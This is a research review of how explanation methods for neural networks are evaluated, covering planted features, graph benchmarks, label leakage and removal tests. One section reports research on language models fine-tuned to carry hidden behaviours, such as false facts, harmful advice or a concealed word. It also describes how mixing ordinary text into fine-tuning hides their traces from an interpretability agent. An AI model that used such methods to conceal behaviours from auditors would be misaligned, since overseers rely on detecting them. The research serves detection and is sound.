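Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, measured how much a wrong reference can matter. They trained three types of network on BA2Motif: GIN and GC, which pass information through a series of trained layers, and GESN, which repeats one layer with untrained weights. All three reached an accuracy of 100%. But the labels also follow a rule that has nothing to do with recognising shapes. A house has six edges and a ring of five has only five, so in a graph of 25 nodes the average number of connections per node is

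$$\frac{2 \times 25}{25} = 2.00 \text{ with a ring}, \qquad \frac{2 \times 26}{25} = 2.08 \text{ with a house}$$

A network can classify every graph correctly by computing only this average. Fontanesi and colleagues therefore built a second reference from the nodes with more than three connections, which push the average up. They scored the same attributions against both references using AUROC, where random attributions score about 0.5 and a perfect match scores 1. CAM is the predecessor of Grad-CAM.

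| Network | Method | Motif as reference | Highly connected nodes as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | Integrated Gradients | 0.776 | 1.000 |
| GESN | CAM | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.412 |
| GIN | CAM | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | Integrated Gradients | 0.893 | 0.958 |
| GC | CAM | 0.843 | 0.965 |

Both methods appear to explain GESN poorly when judged only against the official reference, but both are perfect against the second. The results were similar on two further datasets, where GESN scored between 0.987 and 1.000 against the second reference.

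The argument is somewhat circular, because Fontanesi and colleagues infer each network's rule from the attributions they are checking. A coincidence seems unlikely for GESN, where two methods agree almost perfectly on three datasets. The result for GC is less clear, because they conclude that it recognises the motif, yet its attributions on BA2Motif match the other reference better. An intervention would be more convincing than either score. A researcher could take a graph with a ring, add an edge elsewhere so that the average rises to 2.08, and see whether the answer changes to "house".

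A method can also score well against a planted feature while missing what the model does. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a biased network on data in which the surrounding graph gave clues to the motif. PGExplainer, a popular method, produced much the same explanations as it had for an unbiased network, and they still closely matched the motif. It would look successful if scored against the motif, like the method in the first section that highlighted the lesion in every scan.

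Building the explanation into the network does not necessarily make it true. Self-explaining graph networks select part of the graph and output it as the explanation for their prediction. According to *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, many of these networks can predict as well as possible while their explanations are unrelated to how they infer the label, and most faithfulness measures can fail to detect this.

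### Making the planted feature necessary

The networks in these examples had alternatives to the planted feature. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, remove the alternatives by spoiling the original labels. For a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then plant a feature that matches the new labels. Without the planted feature, no model can expect to exceed an accuracy of

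$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1 - r)$$

If r is 0.5, the new labels are random, and the original content of the pictures doesn't help predict them. A network that gets 95% right must therefore be using the planted feature. A network that guesses has about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 60% right on 200 test pictures, and practically no chance of reaching 95%.

This precaution matters because a network may not rely on a planted feature, even one that perfectly predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier test in which the background of each picture perfectly predicted whether it showed a dog or a bird. Under that test, a correct attribution should highlight only the background. But a network trained on those pictures could do well using the background, the animal or both, so highlighting the animal was not necessarily a mistake.

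They also allow for a network using the absence of a feature as evidence. Suppose pictures of one class have a watermark at the top and pictures of the other class have one at the bottom. A network can classify them by whether the top strip contains a watermark. For a picture with the watermark at the bottom, the faithful explanation is then the empty strip at the top, so the reference has to include both strips.

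For their image tests, Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of similar bird species and trained 100 networks on random labels. Each network had one of five planted features: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. They scored only the networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, about 70% of the total. The score was the share of attribution inside the altered region, which should be close to 100%. This score works even when parts of the feature are redundant, because a network that uses only one corner of the watermark is still using something inside the region.

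None of the five saliency methods consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% on regions that covered 40% of the picture. Evenly spread attribution would have scored 40%, so SHAP achieved about half of the possible improvement. The methods usually detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. The share of attribution in the regions should have risen with a network's accuracy during training, but it rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also found conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones, although developers most need help with the faint ones.

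When r is above 0.5, the original content is useful again, and the planted feature should receive only part of the credit. Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley rule to calculate how much. Let a be the accuracy that a perfect network would have with only some information available, M the planted feature and O the original content. The planted feature's credit is

$$v(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M, O) - a(O)\big]$$

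For r = 0.8, accuracy is 0.5 with no information, at most 0.8 with the original content alone, and 1 with the planted feature. If the original content reaches 0.8, the planted feature gets ½ × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.35 and the original content gets 0.15, so the planted feature should receive at least 70% of the attribution. The share SHAP gave the planted feature fell as expected when r rose, but only for watermarks. The comparison is loose because SHAP divides up the output for one picture, while the formula divides up accuracy over many.

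Even at r = 0.5, the reference is incomplete, because the coin tosses guarantee that the network uses the altered region but not that it uses only that region. A network that detects a brightened patch may compare it with its surroundings, much as the clinic's model subtracted the hum. The surroundings would then affect the output, so they should get credit under the output definition, but the score counts that credit as an error. This may explain part of the shortfall for brightness, though it is harder to apply to watermarks.

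### Planted words

For text, Zhou and colleagues took beer reviews, assigned random labels, and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, so the articles were the only clue to the label. A network with an attention mechanism classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, but over 11 training runs the articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention. They made up 7.9% of the words, so they received barely more attention than they would have if it had been spread evenly.

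In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half were random. When the matching articles were in the first half, one training run put all its attention on them. Across 11 runs, the average share was 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, so that run alone would have made attention look much better than it was on average.

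A plausible cause of the low scores is that this network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention. The representation of "beer" may therefore already include the fact that "the" came before it, and the network could get the clue by attending to "beer". Still, a reader who read the attention weights as scores for individual words would be misled.

Rationale models did better. They select some words and classify the review using only those, so the rest cannot influence the classifier. When every article was a clue, their selections were nearly perfect, except in one version that tended to pick the first few words of the review. When half of the articles were random, the models still selected almost only articles, but they included some random ones and missed some useful ones. The classifier ignored the random articles it saw, but a reader would conclude that they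 had influenced the answer.

### Testing the network before the explanation

Another way to check that a model uses the planted feature is to add the feature to ordinary inputs and see what happens. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, with a hospital tag on all the scans of one age group, children before puberty. They define a spurious score:

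$$\text{Score} = P\big( f(x + \text{tag}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j \big)$$

Here f(x) is the network's answer for scan x, and j is the class that had the tag in training. If the researchers add the tag to 100 scans that the network assigned to other classes, and 90 of the answers change to "before puberty", the score is 0.90. They required a score above 0.85 to count a network as relying on the tag, and below 0.1 to count it as normal. They did the same for knee X-rays and dog breeds, and for two other planted features, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

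The normal networks serve the same purpose as the networks without the shortcut in the watermark experiments. The table shows how similar the saliency maps for tagged pictures were to a map of the tag alone. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. A good method would score high for networks that use the tag and low for those that don't.

| Method | Bone age: uses tag | Bone age: ignores tag | Knee: uses tag | Knee: ignores tag | Dogs: uses tag | Dogs: ignores tag |
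|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog pictures, the plain gradient matched the tag better in networks that ignored the tag than in networks that used it as a shortcut. For SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, the difference between the two groups of networks is within the margin of error. A test that used only the networks with the shortcut would have missed this and made all four methods look fairly good.

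Adebayo and colleagues were mainly interested in users who do not know what to look for and may never inspect a scan with the tag. They compared the two kinds of network using their maps for ordinary scans, and concluded that the methods gave no clear warning. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only between 0.32 and 0.42, so the maps did differ, but this is hard to interpret because two normal networks trained separately might differ as much. When the feature was a blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew about it.

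They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants knew that there might be spurious signals and others didn't. In both groups, the faulty classifier's median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 (undecided) with SmoothGrad maps. Only informed participants who saw TCAV rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a concept named by the user affects the output, so this success depends on someone already suspecting the right concept.

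### Who is at fault when the score is low?

GESN illustrates the difficulty that Akhavan Rahnama (2023) names in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. The blame problem arises when an explanation scores badly and nobody can tell whether the explanation or the model is responsible.

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, approach the same difficulty by tuning the model so that its explanations move closer to the reference or further from it. The attribution method and the images stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the model. A ranking of methods on one model may therefore not hold for another.

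Some researchers leave out the cases that the model gets wrong, so as not to blame the explanation method for the model's mistakes. Katakam (2026) does this in *AGOP-IxG*, using artificial tables of 20 features, five or six of which determine the label. Katakam's reason is that a wrong answer may come from the other features. This removes between 8% and 16% of the test cases, but the model may still have used the wrong features in the rest.

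In the two harder tasks, the networks fitted every training example, even though the labels contained random noise. They probably used the irrelevant features to memorise some of those labels, and may also use these features when they predict correctly. On one task, SHAP gave 41% of its attribution to irrelevant features, while Katakam's own method gave them 24%. That method discards the weaker directions in which the network's output varied across the training data, so it would tend to attribute less to irrelevant features even if the network used them. Its better ranking may therefore mean that it is a better method, or that the planted features used as the reference describe the data better than they describe the network.

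Akhavan Rahnama prefers to take the reference from a model simple enough to read. In logistic regression, each feature contributes its weight times its value to the log-odds of the answer. With weights of 2 and −1 and values of 0.5 and 3, the contributions are 1 and −3, and if a method reports something else, the error lies in the method. The researcher must still choose a definition, because some benchmarks use the weights alone as the reference, which would make the first feature more important for every input. Akhavan Rahnama concedes that a method might explain logistic regression correctly and still fail on the complex models for which people need it.

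### Designing the network as well as the data

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, keep the neural network but set its weights by hand, as XAI-Units does for tables, because training is not reliable enough. In their example, a network trained on pictures with relevant objects planted both in the centre and at the edge reached 100% accuracy on the training data while ignoring the objects in the centre.

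Their main hand-built network receives a picture with patches of several colours and names the colour that covers the most pixels. It needs a part that recognises one exact colour. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, all whole numbers from 0 to 255. For each of the three, the designers combine a few standard units into a detector I that gives 1 for the wanted number and 0 for any other. The colour detector is then

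$$C(r, g, b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose the wanted colour is an orange with the values (255, 127, 0). A pixel of that colour gives 3 − 2 = 1. If the blue value is 10 instead, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. Later layers add up the ones to count the pixels of each colour. Every pixel in a coloured patch therefore matters, and equally so. Pixels of the winning colour count for the answer, and those of the other colours count against it.

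This removes most of the ambiguity that a trained network would bring. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, highlighted the right patches but gave positive scores to some pixels and negative scores to nearby pixels of similar colour. We can't explain this difference by supposing that the network learned something unexpected.

A critic can still object that the network is unnatural. With about 675,000 weights in 17 layers, it is about the size of a small image classifier, but each of its detectors responds to one exact number and falls to zero at the next. The detector's output rises up to that number and falls after it, so the result of a gradient-based method may depend on how the software handles the corner. A trained network may rarely have corners in such awkward places. Zhang and colleagues accept that an evaluation based only on designed networks might be biased, and they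 present their evaluation as a sanity check.

### Language models with planted behaviours

AI safety researchers plant whole behaviours in language models by fine-tuning them (training them further on a smaller dataset). They might train a model to treat a false claim as true, for example, or to give reckless financial advice. They call the result a model organism and use it to test whether a tool that examines a model's internals can discover the behaviour.

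In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that planting a feature can make it too easy to find. They examined 33 model organisms built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six played a game in which they had to hide a word, and one had learned a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

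For each organism, the researchers fed 10,000 ordinary web texts to the model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the internal activations of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one and averaged the differences over all the texts:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here h is the activation in the middle layer, i is the text and j is the position of the token. When the researchers translated the average difference into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens, depending on the organism and model, were relevant to the training data, even though the texts had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top tokens included "culinary". When the researchers added the average difference back to the activations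 while the model wrote, it produced text that resembled its training data.

The researchers then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each organism had learned. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. The comparison agent could only chat with the organism and the original model.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Found the broad topic (grade 2 or more) | Found specific details (grade 4 or more) |
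|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent was mostly right about these models, but its success may not predict success on models that acquired a behaviour in ordinary training. The concern is therefore selection bias rather than unfaithful explanations. Minder and colleagues found few or no such traces after the kind of broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Training on a moderately specialised domain left weaker but partly detectable traces.

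The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. Every document in the fine-tuning data concerns the same subject, so a model can improve its predictions by keeping that subject constantly active. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's values. All three models tested then predicted the fine-tuning data less well. Two predicted ordinary text better, as overfitting would imply. The third predicted it slightly worse, by about as much as when the researchers replaced activations along unrelated directions.

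Minder and colleagues propose mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data to reduce the traces. One ordinary document for every ten on the planted subject already reduced them considerably, and with equal amounts no agent achieved an average grade above 2. However, the models also absorbed the false facts less well. The loss was largest for Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces fell to the baseline with the smallest addition of ordinary text. The agents may therefore have failed partly because the planted behaviour was weaker, not only because it was better hidden. A fair test of a tool would have to vary the traces while holding the strength of the behaviour constant. For now, Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

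### A test that a good method must pass

Planted tests can be useful even if passing one doesn't prove that a method is faithful. Zhou and colleagues describe their requirements as necessary conditions and compare their tests to unit tests in software. They advise developers to try a method on a model that is guaranteed to use a known feature before using it to explain a real model. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that being wrong about one model disproves the claim that a method is faithful for every model of a certain type, but being right about one doesn't show that it is faithful for the others.

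This defence works when the researchers have established what the model uses. It therefore applies to the hand-built networks and, with some reservation about the surroundings, to the coin-toss labels. It doesn't apply to a graph benchmark where high accuracy is the only evidence of what the model uses, because a faithful method can fail there. A failure should also count only against the use that the test represents, since a method that misses a blurred background may still be good at finding hospital tags.

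There is some evidence that the simpler benchmarks are useful. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) ranked explanation methods on three graph datasets, both by agreement with the motif and by whether the highlighted part was necessary and sufficient for the network's answer. The two rankings correlated strongly, as one would expect if the networks mostly used the motifs. This result is less reassuring for networks like GESN, for which the motif is the wrong reference.

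Passing a test is stronger evidence that a method is faithful when fewer unfaithful methods pass too. Suppose 95% of faithful methods would pass a test. If 80% of unfaithful methods would also pass, because the planted feature is bright and easy to find, a pass multiplies the odds that a method is faithful by 95/80, or about 1.2. If only 10% of unfaithful methods would pass, it multiplies the odds by 9.5. Researchers can make it harder for unfaithful methods to pass by keeping the planted feature in the picture and adding a network that ignores it, as Adebayo and colleagues did.

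## Do feature-removal tests reward explanations that give away the label?

Removal tests do not require a planted feature. In one common version, the model is given only the features that the explanation highlights, and the explanation scores well if the model still predicts well. But the choice of features can itself give the model information about the label, whatever their values are.

Suppose each picture contains a shape that determines its label, 0 or 1, and two pixels of random noise, one on the left and one on the right. An explainer receives the whole picture, infers the label from the shape, and shows only the left pixel when the label is 1 and only the right pixel when it is 0. A predictor trained alongside the explainer learns to infer the label from which pixel is visible, and reaches 100% accuracy. The explainer seems to have found the one pixel that matters in each picture,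 although neither pixel's value is related to the label.

A researcher can expose the trick by training another predictor on random subsets of each picture's pixels. The left pixel is visible equally often for both labels in those subsets, so its visibility doesn't indicate the label. When this predictor is given the explainer's selections, it can only guess, so it scores 50%.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give a formal definition of this label leakage. Let S be the set of features shown, x_S their values and y the label. A selector has no label leakage if, for every possible selection,

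$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x_S,\ \text{the selector chose } S)$$

For the left pixel, the probability of label 1 is 0.5 on the left-hand side and 1 on the right-hand side.

Deletion curves and other tests that use the original network are mostly safe from such codes, because that network was never trained on them. Their drawback is that they give the network inputs unlike its training data. ROAR retrains the network to avoid this problem, but the retrained network can then learn the code.

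### One pixel for ten digits

Some published methods behave much like the two-pixel explainer. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines L2X and INVASE, which train a selector and a predictor together. The selector picks features for each input, and the predictor has to classify the input from those features alone. Training rewards accurate predictions from few features, and encoding the label in the choice of features often takes the fewest. The paper proves that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of features selects at most one per input. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so the selector can encode the label by reserving a different pixel for each of the ten digits.

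Their test, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator q to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x, r))\big]$$

Here r is a series of coin tosses, one per feature, that decides which features stay visible, and m hides the others. The coin tosses ignore the picture, so the mask can't carry information about the label. Jethani and colleagues also built a method, REAL-X, whose predictor learns from random masks in the same way. BASE-X is their control, which resembles REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together. On MNIST, where a network that sees the whole picture gets 97.8% right, the results were:

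| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The single pixel that L2X selects predicts the digit little better than a random guess among ten. The researchers tried selecting up to 200 pixels and kept the smallest number that left accuracy within 5% of the full network's. This rule favours short explanations, but it also favours whichever setting best encodes the label in the choice of pixels.

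EVAL-X may underrate INVASE. INVASE appeared to select much the same pixels for every digit, and a selection that never changes cannot encode the label. If the selection really was fixed, the fall from 93.1% to 50.3% must come from the evaluator. The coin tosses used to train EVAL-X leave about 392 of the 784 pixels visible, and almost never fewer than 350, so it gets little training on nearly empty images. Jethani and colleagues report that EVAL-X gave similar results to separate models trained on each subset of features, but training a model for every subset is only feasible when there are few features. The conclusion about L2X still holds because one pixel cannot identify a digit.

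They also tested the methods on 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7%, both close to guessing. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 scans by whether the selected regions gave enough information for the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57. This agrees with the EVAL-X results, though the radiologists' rankings again measure plausibility.

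A code can also arise without the selector using the full capacity of the mask. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, studied models that classify a text using only the words they pick, like those Zhou and colleagues tested on beer reviews. They found that the picking can create a correlation that was not in the original data. Suppose every review ends with a full stop, so its presence does not indicate whether the review is positive. If there are equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and the selector happens to pick the full stop in 80% of the positive ones and 20% of the negative ones, then 80% of the reviews with a selected full stop are positive. The predictor learns this correlation, and its success reinforces the selector's pattern of picking. Cleaning the dataset beforehand would not have prevented this.

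This is sampling bias in the ordinary statistical sense, because the predictor learns from a sample that the selector has distorted. Liu and colleagues look for the resulting correlations by attacking the predictor, then train it not to learn the ones they find. They tested this method on six text and two graph datasets with three types of network, and report that it significantly outperformed recent rationale methods and was comparable to or better than Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model. Better performance does not prove that no code is left, because the attack may miss some correlations.

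### Selecting features without looking at the rest

Random masks detect some leakage after the fact, while Oosterhuis and colleagues wanted a selector that cannot leak. They also define feature leakage, in which the selection reveals the values of hidden features. Their example has two independent features, each 0 or 1, and the label is their sum:

| First feature | Second feature | What the selector shows | Label |
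|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | First feature: 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Second feature: 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Second feature: 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

The selector shows only three of the eight values, but each row still gives the predictor a different input, so the predictor can recover both features and the label every time. If the choice of which values to show revealed nothing, seeing only that the first feature is 1 would leave labels 1 and 2 equally likely.

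Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values that selection shows. A single counterexample therefore proves that a selector leaks. Here, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) have the same first feature, but the selector shows that feature alone only for (1, 1).

The condition is very strict. If a radiologist examines a whole scan and circles the only lesion, a reader can infer that the radiologist found nothing elsewhere. This explanation is honest, but it still leaks information about the hidden part of the scan. A reader who wants a summary may not mind, but a test would be wrong to attribute all the predictive power to the circled region, because some of it came from searching the rest of the scan.

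Their practical method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), reveals features in steps, much as a doctor orders tests one at a time. The choice of the first features can't depend on the input. Each later choice depends only on values already revealed, and a revealed feature can never be hidden again. In the example with the sum, SUWR could reveal the first feature and then decide whether to reveal the second, but determining the label with certainty would require both.

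Oosterhuis and colleagues report that SUWR, using few features, predicts about as well as the best existing methods and overfits less, but it cannot search the whole input before choosing features. If a tumour could be anywhere in a scan, SUWR has to uncover regions until it finds the tumour, and every region it uncovers becomes part of the explanation. They also offer a method that calculates the best possible selector, but it requires the exact probability of every input and label, so it only works on toy problems.

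### What random masks miss

Random masks also have trouble with codes in which the visible features are partly informative. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes a café whose profit depends on sales of different drinks in cold and warm weather. In a simplified version, profit is high on a cold day if hot chocolate sells well, and on a warm day if iced tea does. Half the days are cold, and each drink sells well on half of the cold days and half of the warm days. Ellinson and colleagues call temperature a switch feature because its effect depends on which side of a threshold it falls on.

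Suppose an explainer shows hot chocolate sales on cold days and iced tea sales on warm days, but never the temperature. A jointly trained predictor can tell the weather from which drink it sees. A predictor trained on random masks cannot. If it sees that hot chocolate sold well, it gives high profit a probability of 0.75, because that is right on every cold day and on half the warm ones. But the explainer only shows hot chocolate sales on cold days, so the prediction is always correct:

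| What the explanation shows | Accuracy, joint training | Accuracy, random masks | Probability given to the right answer, random masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drink that matters that day | 100% | 100% | 0.75 |
| The temperature and that drink | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Only the temperature | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

Random masks do not detect the missing temperature when explanations are scored by accuracy. Scoring by probabilities ranks the explanation that includes temperature higher, but it also ranks the code above the last explanation, which is uninformative but honest.

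The 2021 results of Jethani and colleagues include a similar case. They made artificial data with 11 features, in which the sign of the last feature decides which of two rules generates the label. On one dataset, REAL-X selected this feature every time, BASE-X 35.0% of the time and L2X 24.3% of the time. Their accuracies under EVAL-X were 68.6%, 68.5% and 68.4%, so anyone who saw only the accuracies would conclude that the three methods had explained the data equally well. The AUROC from EVAL-X separated them somewhat better, at 0.774, 0.762 and 0.742. However, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for BASE-X and INVASE.

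Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define the problem generally in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes if knowing which inputs it selected helps predict the label beyond what the values of those inputs reveal. An explanation that does not encode contains all the informative inputs that went into producing it. In the café example, such an explanation would have to include the temperature.

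In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR, EVAL-X and FRESH do not reliably rank non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. FRESH trains a new text classifier on the extracted words. EVAL-X does best of the three because it gives its top score only to non-encoding explanations, but it can still rank an encoding explanation above a weaker non-encoding one, as in the café example. Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, ranks the two kinds correctly. It detected encoding in a language model's explanations of the sentiment of film reviews, even though the prompt asked for explanations that did not encode.

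An unfaithful method can also be designed to score well under EVAL-X. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method for film reviews that takes the model's predicted label and selects words more typical of reviews with that label, using no other information about the model. EVAL-X did not flag this method at any length from 10 to 100 words or word pieces, and accuracy rose with length until it matched the 92.5% for full reviews. A second trick, which combined several models' predictions by majority vote, went undetected at 50 words or more.

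The selected words may well have influenced the model, because a sentiment classifier probably responds to typical words. But a method that never examines the model cannot show whether they did, and it would give the same explanation for any other model with the same predictions.

### Filling the gaps with plausible values

The café's code works in practice because many methods replace every hidden feature with the same value, usually zero. The predictor can then infer from a temperature of exactly zero that the selector has hidden it. If the selector hides the temperature only on warm days, zero means "warm", and the predictor is just as accurate as before. The explanation leaves out the temperature on half the days, although the temperature matters every day.

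Ellinson and colleagues' method, Hide&Seek, instead fills the gap with a value drawn at random from the data, such as the temperature on another day, so the predictor cannot easily distinguish the substitute from a real value. The method also mixes real and substitute values in varying proportions instead of choosing one or the other, which lets ordinary gradient-based training adjust the selector and predictor together.

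REAL-X avoids the same leak by training its predictor separately, but that predictor has to handle any subset of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Hide&Seek avoids this difficulty and trains quickly, but its protection against leakage is incomplete. The researchers draw each substitute separately, so a substitute can be inconsistent with the visible features. For example, if the substitute temperature is freezing but the visible iced tea sales are at a record high, a predictor that has learned how the features normally vary together could detect that the temperature is false. Drawing a temperature that fits the visible sales would prevent this, but it requires an accurate model of the data. Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage with the simpler substitutes, even when features were highly correlated.

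### Explanations that omit the evidence against a label

A method can leak the label without joint training. SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients explain a particular class, and give low or negative scores to features that count against it. A test that keeps only the highest-scoring features throws away this opposing evidence. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, give the example of a discharge note that says a patient "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital. An explanation for the class "will return" could drop the word "denies", and the remaining "chest pain" might imply an 80% chance.

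Telling an explainer the true label can greatly raise its score on a feature-removal test. Suppose half of a group of patients are ill, and each of two independent blood tests is right 80% of the time. Both are right for 64% of patients, both are wrong for 4%, and they disagree for 32%. Someone who sees both results can only guess when they disagree, and so is right for 64% + 16% = 80% of patients. Now suppose an explainer shows only one of the two results for each patient, choosing the one that matches the true diagnosis whenever they disagree. A reader who trusts that result is right for 64% + 32% = 96% of patients.

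Random masks can't detect when an explanation gives away the label, because the evaluator reads a single blood test correctly and the fault is that the explainer had access to the true label. Jethani and colleagues prove that explanations computed with the true label can predict it better than the complete input does, and that explanations computed without it cannot do so on average. They also found this inflation with popular methods on clinical data.

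Using the model's predicted label instead solves only part of the problem. In the same example, accuracy returns to 80%. But when the blood tests disagree and the model predicts "ill", the explanation shows only the positive result, and the reader believes the patient is 80% likely to be ill when the true figure is 50%. A doctor who reads only the highlighted passages of a patient's notes could be misled in the same way.

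Jethani and colleagues recommend methods designed to preserve the probabilities of all the classes. Two of these, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, are variants of SHAP that measure how far hiding a feature moves these probabilities from those implied by the full input. For the patient with conflicting results, showing one blood test moves the probability from 50% to 80% or 20%, and these methods penalise both shifts equally. They therefore favour showing both results or neither. This summarises the evidence better, but it does not answer the specific question of what counted in favour of "ill".

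### Retraining after removal

Leakage has the opposite effect in ROAR, which removes the highlighted pixels and gives an explanation a better score when accuracy falls further. Suppose an explanation covers a bird exactly. Replacing the bird with a constant colour leaves a bird-shaped gap, and a retrained network may recognise the species from the outline. If it does, accuracy stays high and the explanation scores poorly. In a test that keeps the highlighted pixels and removes the rest, the same outline would raise the explanation's score.

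Jethani and colleagues cite 2022 work by Rong and colleagues to support the point that retrained models can infer the label from where pixels are missing. Rong and colleagues developed an alternative called ROAD (remove and debias), which fills the gaps with noisy values instead of a constant colour to make the outline harder to see. In 2026, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues objected in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that changing the fill-in value can introduce its own bias. For example, a test that fills the gaps with something other than the baseline used by Integrated Gradients measures something different from what the method calculated.

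Cai and colleagues trace some of ROAR's odd results to the sign of the attributions. ROAR removes pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest, so the last ones left have large negative attributions. These pixels count against the class being explained, but they are often highly informative. A feature can even support a class and still get a negative attribution. Suppose a network gives two classes raw scores of 1 and 0, which makes the first class 73% likely. A new feature adds 1 to the first score and 2 to the second. The scores are now equal and the first class is only 50% likely, so the feature gets a negative attribution for that class even though it increased the class's raw score. ROAR leaves such features in the image, and the retrained network uses them.

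Cai and colleagues tested three methods on small image collections (MNIST, CIFAR10 and STL10) by removing 90% of each picture and retraining. Under ROAR, which removes the pixels ranked most important, plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the picture) and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random removal. Their ranking varied, with Integrated Gradients best on STL10 and worst on MNIST. When they instead kept only the top 10% of pixels, Integrated Gradients came first on all three collections.

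Retraining is slow, so they also developed a version that keeps the top pixels but adjusts only the network's final layer. It runs about 100 times faster with a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the training rounds. They pair it with a test that removes pixels by absolute score, which solves the sign problem. The table gives the area between the accuracy curves of the two tests, so a higher number means a method separates important pixels from unimportant ones more clearly. The last column is for a variant of Integrated Gradients that also averages over noise.

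| Pictures and network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Smoothed Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 | not tested |
| CIFAR10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 | not tested |
| STL10, EfficientNet | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 | not tested |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 | 30.1 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 | 30.1 |

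The sign problem is real, and removing pixels by absolute score is a simple fix. The case for keeping pixels instead is weaker. Cai and colleagues support it partly by noting that a test that keeps pixels ranks Integrated Gradients first, as the theory behind that method predicts. But a test chosen because it agrees with the theory cannot check whether the theory holds for real networks.

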